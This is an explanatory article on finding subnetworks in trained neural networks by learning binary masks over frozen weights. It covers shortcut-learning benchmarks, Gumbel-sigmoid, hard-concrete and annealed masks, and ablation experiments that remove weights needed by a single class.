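# Subnetworks in trained neural networks: isolating the weights behind a class and removing the weights behind a shortcut

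## Shortcuts, subnetworks and what a study can test

A neural network that classifies images or texts can give right answers for an unintended reason. It may label a photograph "cow" because of the grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Researchers call this reliance on an accompanying cue a shortcut. One way to study a shortcut is to switch off some parts of the network, leave the rest as they were after training, and measure what the remaining network, called a subnetwork, can still do. Some studies use this method to isolate the weights behind a single class, and others use it to extract a subnetwork that works without the shortcut.

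A classifier gives an input a score for each class on a fixed list and picks the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores with layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum on, usually after replacing negative sums with zero. Image networks mostly use filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and give a high output wherever a certain pattern occurs. Several studies of coloured digits use the same small network, which has four layers of filters. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 240 filters and 531,210 weights.

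Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the scores for an example lie from its correct label, and gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the list of all weights, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. The formula does not distinguish a good reason for a low loss from a bad one, and a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data supplies only 1% of the terms.

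### The coloured digits

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a test of shortcuts, called Biased MNIST, by colouring the backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour. Suppose 99% of the sevens have a blue background and the rest have one of the other nine colours, and likewise for every other digit. Background colour is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The shape of the digit is the core feature. A network that uses only colour scores 99% on the training images, but about 10% if the colours are random, the same as guessing.

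A held-out test set does not reveal this network's reliance on colour, because images from the same source have the same colours. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that pass a test on data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout, but no better than random guessing once the positions changed.

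Testing for a shortcut therefore takes examples that break the correlation. An example is bias-aligned if the spurious feature points to its right label, like a seven on blue, and bias-conflicting if it does not. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, build their unbiased test set from equal numbers of every combination of label and spurious feature, and accuracy on such a set is the unbiased accuracy. With ten digits and ten colours, one image in ten is still aligned by chance:

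unbiased accuracy = 0.1 × accuracy on aligned images + 0.9 × accuracy on conflicting images

The pure colour reader gets all of the aligned images and none of the conflicting ones, hence its 10%.

It is an idealised extreme, though. Bahng and colleagues built one by shrinking every filter to a single pixel, so the network had access to colours but not shapes, and it did score 10.0%. A vanilla model, meaning a network trained in the ordinary way on the biased data, scored 89.1% at the same 99% correlation. Roughly 600 conflicting images among 60,000 were enough for it to learn most of the task. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues trained the same architecture in *Debiasing surgeon* (2024), as did De Moura Matos and colleagues two years later. The table gives the unbiased accuracy of the three vanilla models, in per cent.

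| Aligned share of training images | Bahng and colleagues | Nahon and colleagues | De Moura Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 46.0 | 66.1 |
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 10.0 | about 10 |

At 99.9%, with about 60 conflicting images left, the ordinary network does classify by colour. The row above is somewhat suspect, because its three results range from 33% to 66% for what should be the same experiment. A subnetwork's gain over "the vanilla model" at that level therefore depends heavily on whose vanilla model is used as the baseline.

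A correlation in the data does not always produce a shortcut. Nam and colleagues used Coloured MNIST, in a variant where the digit itself is coloured. With 99% of the images aligned, their vanilla model reached 50.3% unbiased accuracy at naming the digit. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature, it scored 99.97%. They interpret this to mean that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. The training losses fit this interpretation. On the digit task, the loss on aligned images dropped quickly to near zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. The variants are easy to confuse because *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) uses the name Coloured MNIST for both foreground and background colours. The 50% and 89% figures come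 from different images and different networks, so they are not directly comparable.

### The other datasets and worst-group accuracy

Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same design to small photographs of ten kinds of object. Most images in each class have one type of damage, such as fog or altered contrast, and this damage is the spurious feature. It is a harder test than the digits. With 99% of the training images aligned, the vanilla model of Nam and colleagues had an unbiased accuracy of 22.7%, compared with 80.0% for a network trained on images without the correlation.

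In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the spurious feature occurs naturally. The task is to say whether a person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Researchers commonly use a second measure here, worst-group accuracy. They split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy on the group with the lowest. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that a standard model had a test accuracy of 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group. The model had fitted the training images almost perfectly in every group, with 99.9% accuracy on the worst, so it had fitted the rare faces without learning a rule that carried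 over to new ones.

CivilComments contains about 450,000 online comments labelled toxic or not, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group of people, such as women or Muslims. Studies score models on it in two ways. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) combines each of eight identities with the two labels and takes the lowest of the 16 accuracies. De Moura Matos and colleagues check only whether a comment mentions any identity, which gives four groups and makes their worst-case accuracy a less strict measure.

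MNLI, also written MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset has at least two shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues studied negation words such as "never", which are associated with the label "contradiction" when they appear in the second sentence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies word overlap. Among training pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first, the first implies the second in 2,158 pairs and does not in 261. The paper's challenge set, HANS, has 10,000 examples for each of three such heuristics, half of them built so that the heuristic gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge". BERT, a state-of-the-art language model in 2019, got 0% of these swaps right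 after training on MNLI.

These benchmarks are old but still used. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses four of them, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on coloured digits and CelebA. The second paper also gives a reason for caution about worst-group accuracy. One competing method did slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the smallest group changed between training and test.

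A low score on conflicting examples does not show that a network failed to learn the core feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Their ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, which rose to 91.1% when they retrained only its last layer on data with equal groups. A network trained from the start to do well on its worst group reached 90.0% after the same retraining. The lower layers of the ordinary network already contained the necessary information about birds, but its last layer gave that information too little weight. However, retraining a layer puts new weights into the network, while a subnetwork search has to succeed by deleting weights alone.

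### Masks and what they remove

A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each part that the search may remove. Multiplying each weight by its entry gives the subnetwork $f(x; m \odot \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the trained weights and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A one keeps the weight at its trained value and a zero deletes it.

A tiny example network tells zeros from ones. Its colour input is +1 for a red background and −1 for green, and its shape input is +1 for a closed loop and −1 for a single stroke. Neuron A computes 3 × colour + 1 × shape, and neuron B computes 1 × colour + 2 × shape. The output adds A and B, each with a weight of 1, so the network has six weights in all. For simplicity, the neurons pass negative sums on unchanged. A positive output means "zero" and a negative output means "one". In the training data, most zeros are red and most ones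 are green.

The full network computes 4 × colour + 3 × shape, and its output follows colour whenever the two disagree. One mask deletes the two colour weights. Another deletes neuron A, its two incoming weights and its outgoing weight.

| Image | Full network | Without the two colour weights | Without neuron A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red loop (a zero, aligned) | +7 | +3 | +3 |
| Green stroke (a one, aligned) | −7 | −3 | −3 |
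| Red stroke (a one, conflicting) | +1, wrong | −3 | −1 |
| Green loop (a zero, conflicting) | −1, wrong | +3 | +1 |

Unstructured pruning deletes single weights, while structured pruning deletes whole neurons, filters or attention heads (the units of a language model that bring in information from other words). Sparsity is the share of weights removed. The first mask removes two of six weights, for a sparsity of 33%, and the second removes three of six, for 50%. Some papers instead use "sparsity" for the share that remains.

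Both masks correct the two errors, but only the weight mask makes the output independent of colour. Neuron B mixes the two features, and a mask over neurons can only keep or remove the whole neuron. Nahon and colleagues expect this difficulty in real networks, where information about the spurious feature may be spread over many neurons. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, prefer to mask individual weights because two computations can pass through the same neuron and still depend on different weights. Structured pruning has a practical advantage, because a network with fewer filters runs faster on ordinary hardware.

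Much of the interest in subnetworks goes back to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). The hypothesis holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin found such "winning tickets" that were no more than 10–20% of the original size. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports later support from experiments and theory, with efficiency and scale remaining open problems. Unlike winning tickets, which are reset to their starting weights and retrained, the subnetworks in shortcut research keep the full network's trained weights.

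### Necessary, sufficient, specific, and there beforehand

When a search finds a mask that gives good accuracy, what this proves depends on which of four questions about the subnetwork the study tested.

A necessity test removes a subnetwork and checks whether the network loses the function. Removing enough weights ruins any network, so the loss is little evidence of necessity unless removing equally many other weights does less harm. The result is also ambiguous if the function survives, because other weights may duplicate the work of those removed.

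To test whether a subnetwork is sufficient for a function, the experimenter keeps only that subnetwork and checks whether the function survives. If it does, those weights can perform the function alone. The full network may still perform it some other way, and a different subnetwork might also have passed the test.

Specificity is about whether the part does anything besides carry the shortcut. In the tiny network, removing neuron A eliminates the errors, but A also supplies a third of the shape signal. To claim that some weights carry only a shortcut, a study has to measure the network's use of both features before and after removing those weights. A rise in unbiased accuracy is not enough, because it shows only that colour decides fewer answers. In the last column of the table, for example, every answer is right, but colour still affects every score.

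An experiment by Csordás and colleagues answers these three questions well. They trained a plain network to add two separate pairs of numbers, each modulo 100, and then searched for the weights behind one of the pairs. With only those weights kept, the network had 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%, the level of chance, on the other. When the researchers inverted the mask to remove exactly those weights, accuracy on the pair fell to 20% on average, with a wide spread between runs, and stayed at 94% on the other. The weights were sufficient for their pair, very nearly specific to it, and necessary for most, but perhaps not all, of the performance on it.

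It is hardest to establish whether the subnetwork existed before the search. With 240 filters to keep or drop there are about 10⁷² possible subnetworks, and with a mask over single weights there are vastly more. Choosing among them by gradient descent is itself a kind of training, even though no weight changes. One check is the random-weight control, which runs the same mask search on an untrained network. If the search does as well there, its success is little evidence of what ordinary training put into the weights. The search data matter just as much. Nahon and colleagues searched with images whose colours were independent of the digits, while De Moura Matos and colleagues used only the biased training images. On unbiased images, a mask that keeps the part of the network that reads colour scores 10%, so searching with them favours masks that rely on shape. Some of the resulting accuracy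 may therefore come from the search data and not from the trained network.

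## How a mask is learned over frozen weights

Gradient descent changes numbers by small amounts, but a mask entry is either 0 or 1. The entry can be computed by rounding an adjustable number, but a rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its slope doesn't indicate which way to adjust the number. Mask training therefore needs a substitute for that slope. Csordás and colleagues combine such a substitute with random sampling, and the other common methods differ from theirs in only a few steps.

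### One weight, step by step

The researchers first train the network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights. They then choose a target task, such as adding one of the two pairs of numbers, and give each weight $w_i$ a logit $l_i$. A logit is a real number that encodes a probability, here the probability $p_i$ of keeping the weight:

$$p_i=\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}},\qquad l_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

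The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any real number to a number between 0 and 1. Every logit starts at ln 9, or about 2.20, which gives a keep-probability of 0.9.

At each training step the program draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ for every weight, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log\left(\log U_1/\log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The noise it adds to the logit is the difference of two terms of the form −log(−log U), each of which follows a Gumbel distribution. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $s_i$ tends to be to 0 or 1. The program then rounds $s_i$ to get the mask entry $b_i$, which is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the network runs with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$.

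In this example, a weight has its starting logit of 2.20 and the temperature is 1. If $U_1$ = 0.5 and $U_2$ = 0.2, their logarithms are −0.693 and −1.609. The ratio of these logarithms is 0.431, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.84. Subtracting −0.84 from the logit gives 3.04, whose sigmoid is about 0.95. This sample rounds to 1, so the weight is kept. If $U_1$ = 0.2 and $U_2$ = 0.9, the ratio is 15.3 and its logarithm is 2.73. Subtracting 2.73 from the logit gives −0.53, whose sigmoid is 0.37. This sample rounds to 0, so the weight is dropped for this step.

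This happens one time in ten. The sample falls below 0.5 exactly when the noise outweighs the logit, that is, when log U₁ / log U₂ is greater than 9. Both logarithms are negative, so the condition amounts to $U_1 < U_2^9$. For a given $U_2$ the chance of this is $U_2^9$, and averaging over all values of $U_2$ gives

$$P(b_i=0)=\int_0^1 u^{9}\,du=\frac{1}{10}$$

The same calculation with any other logit gives a keep-probability of exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. The temperature does not affect this probability, because dividing a number by $\tau$ does not change its sign.

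### The straight-through estimator

The substitute for the missing slope is the straight-through estimator. Csordás and colleagues write it as

$$b_i=\left[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\right]_{\text{stop}}+s_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The subscript "stop" means that the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. In the forward calculation the two $s_i$ cancel, and $b_i$ is a clean 0 or 1. In the gradient calculation only the last term counts, as if no rounding had taken place. For a loss $L$ and a masked weight $w_i'=w_ib_i$, the logit receives the gradient

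$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i'}\;w_i\;\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}$$

Suppose the weight in the example is 0.5 and the loss has a slope of −2 at that weight, so a larger value would lower the loss. The sample was 0.954, which makes the last factor 0.044. The gradient is −2 × 0.5 × 0.044 = −0.044, so a descent step raises the logit slightly. A dropped weight also receives a gradient, because the formula uses its frozen value rather than the zero that replaced it, so a weight can come back after the search has begun to remove it.

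The formula is approximate because it uses the slope of the loss at the current value, whereas deleting a weight is a jump, and the loss may curve in between. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) object to the estimator because this makes its gradients biased, so averaging over many samples does not remove the error. Csordás and colleagues reply that the errors at least do not build up from layer to layer, because any path from the loss to a logit passes through only one rounding step. To reduce the random part of the error, they split each batch of training examples into four to eight parts and draw a separate mask for each.

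They also argue that the temperature can be chosen freely, and set it to 1 throughout, because it does not affect the rounded masks and their optimiser, Adam, rescales each logit's steps. Adam does correct for the overall scale of the gradient, but the factor $s_i(1-s_i)$ also depends on the temperature. At a low temperature, most samples are close to 0 or 1 and pass on almost no gradient, while the few near 0.5 pass on a large one.

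### The penalty, and what counts as needed

So far nothing removes a weight that is irrelevant to the target task. Its gradient is near zero, and its logit would stay at 2.20. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss,

$$r=\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

which pulls every logit down with the same constant force $\alpha$. A logit holds its place only if the task pulls it up at least as hard. When training ends, a threshold gives the final mask: the weight stays if $\sigma(l_i)$ is above 0.5, that is, if its logit is positive.

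Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which deleting a weight raises the loss, averaged over the sampled masks for all other weights. The exact gradient of the expected loss pushes the weight's logit up with a force of $p_i(1-p_i)\Delta$, which is largest at a keep-probability of one half, where it equals $\Delta/4$. The logit of a weight with $\Delta$ below $4\alpha$ therefore keeps falling, while that of a more useful weight can settle above the threshold. The straight-through estimator only approximates this gradient, and $\Delta$ changes as other weights are removed, but whether a weight counts as needed still depends on how its $\Delta$ compares with $\alpha$, which the experimenter sets.

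Csordás and colleagues choose the penalty strength $\alpha$ by training a mask on the network's full original task. They raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to fall, then lower it until the subnetwork keeps, for example, more than 95% of the original performance. If $\alpha$ is too low, useless weights stay in every mask, and functions appear to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, training removes weights that the task depends on. In their tests on addition and multiplication, the exact value mattered little, and the same value worked for networks of different sizes.

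Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) were more lenient in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, which looks for the smallest subnetworks of BERT that perform certain grammatical tasks. They tried penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 125 and took the largest that kept accuracy within 10% of what retraining all the weights achieves. If one study reports a sparsity of 80% and another 60%, the difference may therefore reflect only different tolerances for lost accuracy.

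When two weights are redundant, deleting either one alone doesn't hurt performance, so random sampling may decide which one the search removes. Csordás and colleagues found an extreme case with SCAN, a dataset of short commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into moves. The network represented each word by a long list of numbers, so its input layer had many interchangeable routes. None of them had a high keep-probability, and the threshold deleted the entire layer. Shortening the lists to 16 numbers solved the problem. The final probabilities usually cluster near 0 and 1, and the exact threshold hardly matters, but this case shows that a weight can also have a low keep-probability because other weights can replace it.

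### Why the mask has to be binary

Rounding the mask entries to 0 or 1 adds a step, but it prevents the mask from rescaling the weights. Neuron A in the tiny network computed 3 × colour + 1 × shape. Deleting weights can turn this into 3 × colour, 1 × shape or nothing. While both weights remain, colour determines the result whenever the two features disagree. An entry of 0.2 on the colour weight would instead give 0.6 × colour + 1 × shape, and shape would determine the result in those cases. The trained neuron doesn't contain that rule. The search would have created it by adjusting a weight, much as ordinary training does. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, insist on binary masks because the search would otherwise learn the sizes of the weights too.

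### Hard-concrete masks

The hard-concrete mask of Louizos and colleagues avoids the straight-through estimator. It starts from nearly the same random sample, written here with the same symbols:

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+l}{\tau}\right),\qquad z=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\bigr)$$

The noise comes from a single uniform number $u$ and has the same distribution as in the Gumbel-sigmoid. The two methods differ in the second formula, which stretches the sample to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With the paper's temperature of 2/3 and a logit of zero, the mask entry $z$ is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and in between in the rest. The in-between values provide a true gradient, and the exact zeros remove weights completely, which a plain sigmoid sample can't do because it never reaches zero.

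Stretching also makes it possible to calculate the chance that an entry is not zero, and the penalty is the sum of these chances:

$$\lambda\sum_i P(z_i\neq 0)=\lambda\sum_i\sigma\!\left(l_i-\tau\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

This is $\lambda$ times the expected value of the so-called L0 norm, the number of nonzero entries. Ideally, a weight stays if deleting it would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$. That is easier to interpret than a penalty on logits, which keeps acting on a weight long after its keep-probability is practically zero.

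The weakness of the hard-concrete method is that its final mask may not be binary. After training, Louizos and colleagues replace the random sample with a fixed entry, $\min(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\sigma(l)-0.1))$. A logit of zero gives an entry of 0.5, which halves the weight, and a binary mask is supposed to rule out such rescaling. This did not matter for their aim of compressing networks during training, but it does when the mask is meant to reveal what a frozen network contains. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) applies hard-concrete masks to a small translation network and uses a threshold to turn the entries into zeros and ones before using the subnetwork.

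Either way, the final network differs from the ones sampled during the search. Savarese and colleagues found this gap to be serious when they pruned image networks whose weights trained along with the mask. With the fixed entries, accuracy was close to guessing once more than 90% of the weights were gone. Drawing several random masks and keeping the best one helped a great deal. Even so, the method could remove only 13.6% of the weights of a 20-layer network before accuracy fell by more than two points, compared with 94.4% for their own method. They were testing a competing method against their own, and the weights were trainable, so the numbers do not carry over directly to frozen networks. Cao and colleagues used hard-concrete masks on frozen BERT weights with good results, but they adjusted the procedure. They kept the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training and raised it steadily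 over the next half, so that the search could find a working subnetwork before shrinking it.

### Thresholded scores

A simpler method does without random samples. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, give each weight in BERT's layers, some 84 million in all, a real-valued score $\hat m$. The mask entry $m$ is 1 if the score reaches a threshold $\phi$ and 0 if it does not. The update passes the gradient straight from the entry to the score, with a learning rate $\eta$:

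$$\hat m\leftarrow\hat m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

Without random draws, the same scores always give the same mask, so the search and the final test use the same kind of network. But the gradient is still biased, and the search tests the removal of a weight only after its score has crossed the threshold. The initial scores also matter. Liu and colleagues set them according to the size of the weights, so large weights start with higher scores whether or not they serve the target task.

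They also fix the sparsity in advance and look for the best subnetwork at that level, which makes it easy to compare subnetworks of equal size. But removing a preset 70% of the weights does not show that the task needs the remaining 30%. To show that, one has to repeat the search at many sparsity levels and see where performance breaks down. Good subnetworks took longer training to find at high sparsity levels.

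### Annealed gates

The third alternative, continuous sparsification, begins with soft mask entries, or gates, and hardens them gradually. Savarese and colleagues multiplied each weight by $\sigma(m/\tau)$, where $m$ is the trainable number. They lowered the temperature $\tau$ from 1 to 1/200 during training and penalized the sum of the gates. They trained the weights and mask together, but *Break It Down* (2023) and *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applied the method to frozen networks to study their internal structure.

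The two shortcut studies on coloured digits use different gates. Nahon and colleagues leave a weight or neuron unchanged if $m$ is positive and multiply it by $2\sigma(m/\tau)$ if $m$ is negative. They halve the temperature $\tau$ whenever performance on held-out data stops improving, until the gates behave like a binary mask. De Moura Matos and colleagues gate only whole neurons and filters, and their gates are binary from the start. Each gate passes the output unchanged if $\sigma(m/\tau)$ is at least 0.5 and blocks it otherwise. The table gives each method's gate value for a slightly negative and a slightly positive $m$.

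| Temperature | Savarese and colleagues, m = −0.1 / +0.1 | Nahon and colleagues, m = −0.1 / +0.1 | De Moura Matos and colleagues, m = −0.1 / +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 / 0.525 | 0.950 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.310 / 0.690 | 0.620 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 1/64 | 0.002 / 0.998 | 0.003 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

In the first column of gates, every weight starts at half its trained value when $m$ is zero, as in the circuit-probing study, so the search does not start from the trained network. The gates of Nahon and colleagues start fully open, so their search begins with the vanilla model, but it also passes through a phase of weakened weights. In the last column, the temperature changes only the gradient, which comes from a straight-through estimator, and does not affect the network's output.

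Annealing requires a temperature schedule, and a poor one can end the search for a mask too early. As the temperature falls, the sigmoid flattens on both sides of its jump, so the gradients vanish and the mask stops changing. De Moura Matos and colleagues halve the temperature every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) until it falls below 0.001, which takes ten halvings, or 100 epochs.

Annealing also doesn't offer direct control over sparsity. In the tests of Savarese and colleagues, the strength of the penalty had little effect within the range they tried, while the starting value of $m$ had a strong effect. This makes it hard to treat the number of surviving weights as a property of the network. The method of De Moura Matos and colleagues has no term that penalizes the number of filters. A filter that does not affect the loss receives no gradient, so it stays at $m$ = 0 and counts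 as kept. Their subnetworks may therefore include filters that do nothing for the task.

*Reservoir of Importance* (2026) uses one parameter to control the sharpness of the mask entries and another to control the randomness of the draws, two effects that a single temperature tends to mix. It divides the logits by the second parameter, so a larger value makes the draws more random. In the Gumbel-sigmoid, for instance, halving a logit of 2.20 would lower the keep-probability from 0.90 to 0.75. Both parameters shrink during training, so the search tries many masks early on and settles on a few towards the end.

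### One gate for many weights

All of these methods can use one gate for a group of weights. Cao and colleagues varied the group size in BERT, whose layers contain 72 matrices of size 768 × 768. One gate per matrix gives 72 gates, one per neuron gives 55,296, and one per weight gives about 42 million. Coarser gates take less compute to train and less memory to store, but they separate functions less finely.

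*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) implements much of this in a software library for common image and language models. It offers hard-concrete masks and continuous sparsification, each for individual weights or neurons. It also includes a baseline that deletes the smallest weights, so users can check whether a learned mask achieves anything that a crude rule would not.

### How much two masks overlap

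Once a search has produced masks for two tasks, $A$ and $B$, the obvious question is how many weights they share. Csordás and colleagues use two measures, intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoMin):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Suppose mask $A$ keeps 100 weights, mask $B$ keeps 380, and they share 90. The union contains 390 weights, so the IoU is 90/390, or 0.23, and the IoMin is 90/100, or 0.9. Now suppose both masks keep 100 weights and share 38. The IoU is 38/162, again 0.23, but the IoMin is only 0.38. The low IoU in the first case comes mostly from the difference in size, since nearly all of $A$ lies inside $B$. In one of the networks studied, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not have exceeded 0.26 even if multiplication had used every weight that addition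 did.

Neither number means much without a reference value. Two random masks that each keep a share $q$ of the weights have an expected IoU of roughly $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.05 if they keep 10% of the weights and 0.82 if they keep 90%. Network size also affects the overlap, because a network with little spare capacity has to use the same weights for several functions. Where possible, Csordás and colleagues therefore delete weights and measure how much performance drops instead of relying on the amount of overlap.

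They used overlap to check whether the search is repeatable. In each of ten image networks, they chose ten random pairs of classes and trained two masks per pair with different random draws. The two masks had an average IoU of 93%. In a second check, on a network that adds two pairs of numbers, they copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, so that the layers in between received identical signals for both. The masks for the two additions then coincided almost completely in those layers, so the method does not always find separate weights.

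## Ablation experiments: weights that only one class needs

Ablation means removing part of a trained network to find out what the network can no longer do. A learned mask can identify which part to remove. The experimenter leaves one class out of the mask search, deletes the weights that the mask excludes, and tests which ability is lost. Csordás and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The usual view was that image networks rely heavily on features shared between classes, so there was little reason to expect many weights that serve only one class.

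### The experiment with one class left out

Their simplest network has four layers of filters, with 480 filters in total, and an output layer that computes the ten class scores. They trained it normally and froze its weights. A search on all ten classes then produced a control mask, which keeps the weights needed for the whole task. Ten further searches each used images from only nine classes. If a weight helps only with airplanes and the search data contains no airplanes, deleting it doesn't hurt performance, so the penalty should remove it.

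A search on nine classes would also cut the connections to the missing class's output score, so the network would fail on that class for a trivial reason. To prevent this, the researchers used the control mask for the output layer in all ten cases, so any damage had to come from the layers that detect features. They tested every subnetwork on all ten classes and recorded a confusion matrix, a table of how often images of each class receive each label. Subtracting the control mask's matrix shows which labels the images of the missing class received instead.

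Performance on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, depending on the class. Performance on the other nine barely changed, and the researchers suspect that those small drops may be noise from the mask sampling. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% validation accuracy, performance on the missing class fell almost to zero. When the researchers trained the small network without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the drops were roughly 30–40% smaller. They conclude that the feature detectors depend heavily on class-exclusive weights, whose removal harms one class and leaves the others nearly intact.

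Without the airplane weights, the network labels airplanes as birds and ships, and the researchers point out that all three often have a blue background. Trucks and cars are also closely linked, probably because both have tyres and stand on roads. The confusions look similar in all three networks, which suggests that they come from the data rather than the architecture.

The airplane weights seem to detect something about the object, and without them the network seems to fall back on a shortcut, the sky or water in the background. But Csordás and colleagues inferred this from the confusion matrix and did not change any backgrounds. The network might instead confuse airplanes with birds because both have wings, and with ships because both are large and made of metal. Pasting the same airplanes onto green or grey backgrounds would show whether the blue background matters.

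### What a search gains by damaging the missing class

A more serious problem with the inference is that the search includes no images labeled "airplane". "Airplane" is therefore always a wrong answer, so lowering its score lowers the loss.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a ship a probability of 0.7 for "ship", 0.2 for "airplane" and 0.1 for everything else. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, here 0.36. If the search deletes weights in a way that eliminates the airplane score, the other probabilities grow in proportion, so "ship" rises to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and the loss drops to 0.13. The fixed output mask does not prevent this, because the search can still change the earlier layers' input to the airplane score. The search may therefore delete weights that are useful for airplanes even if the penalty alone would not have removed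 them.

One reported result fits this explanation rather well. Removing the weights exclusive to cats made the network better at classifying dogs, and vice versa. A network that had merely stopped outputting "cat" would show the same improvement, since it would no longer misclassify dogs as cats.

Redundancy could also make weights look exclusive to one class when they aren't. For example, the full network might use a wing detector for both airplanes and birds, even though a beak detector is enough to recognize birds. If the search leaves out airplanes, the penalty would delete the wing detector because birds don't need it. The remaining network would then fail on airplanes but still recognize birds, so the wing detector would look exclusive to airplanes.

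One control is to compute the loss from only the nine remaining scores, which would remove the incentive to suppress the tenth. Another is to train a mask on all ten classes but force it to be as small as the nine-class mask. If this mask still classified all ten classes well, the airplane class would not need the extra weights, and its collapse would be due to the choice of search data. The random-weight control is also useful, since a mask trained on nine classes over an untrained network would presumably fail on the tenth too. To test whether the other nine classes make no use of the deleted weights, one could delete only those weights from the full network and measure the loss on the nine classes, which is more sensitive than accuracy.

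Csordás and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment shows that a network can still classify nine classes without a set of weights whose removal ruins its performance on the tenth. They ran none of these controls on their masks, and the experiment does not show whether the network originally used those weights for the other nine classes, or how much of the damage the search itself caused.

### Two adders in one network

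Their arithmetic experiments are cleaner because each function has its own mask, which the researchers could invert. In the network that adds two pairs of numbers, each pair has its own input and output neurons.

The researchers tested deleting either pair's weights in a plain feedforward network and in an LSTM, a network that processes input over several time steps and carries an internal state from one step to the next. One version of the LSTM received both pairs together, and the other received them one after the other. The table gives the average accuracy on each pair after the deletion. All networks started at 100%, and chance is 1%. For the last column, they deleted a pair's weights only in the hidden layers and applied the control mask for the full task to the input and output layers.

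| Network | Deleted weights | All layers: pair 1 / pair 2 | Hidden layers only: pair 1 / pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1 | 20 / 94 | 7 / 62 |
| Feedforward | Pair 2 | 92 / 21 | 63 / 8 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Pair 1 | 2 / 100 | 16 / 97 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Pair 2 | 99 / 2 | 99 / 16 |
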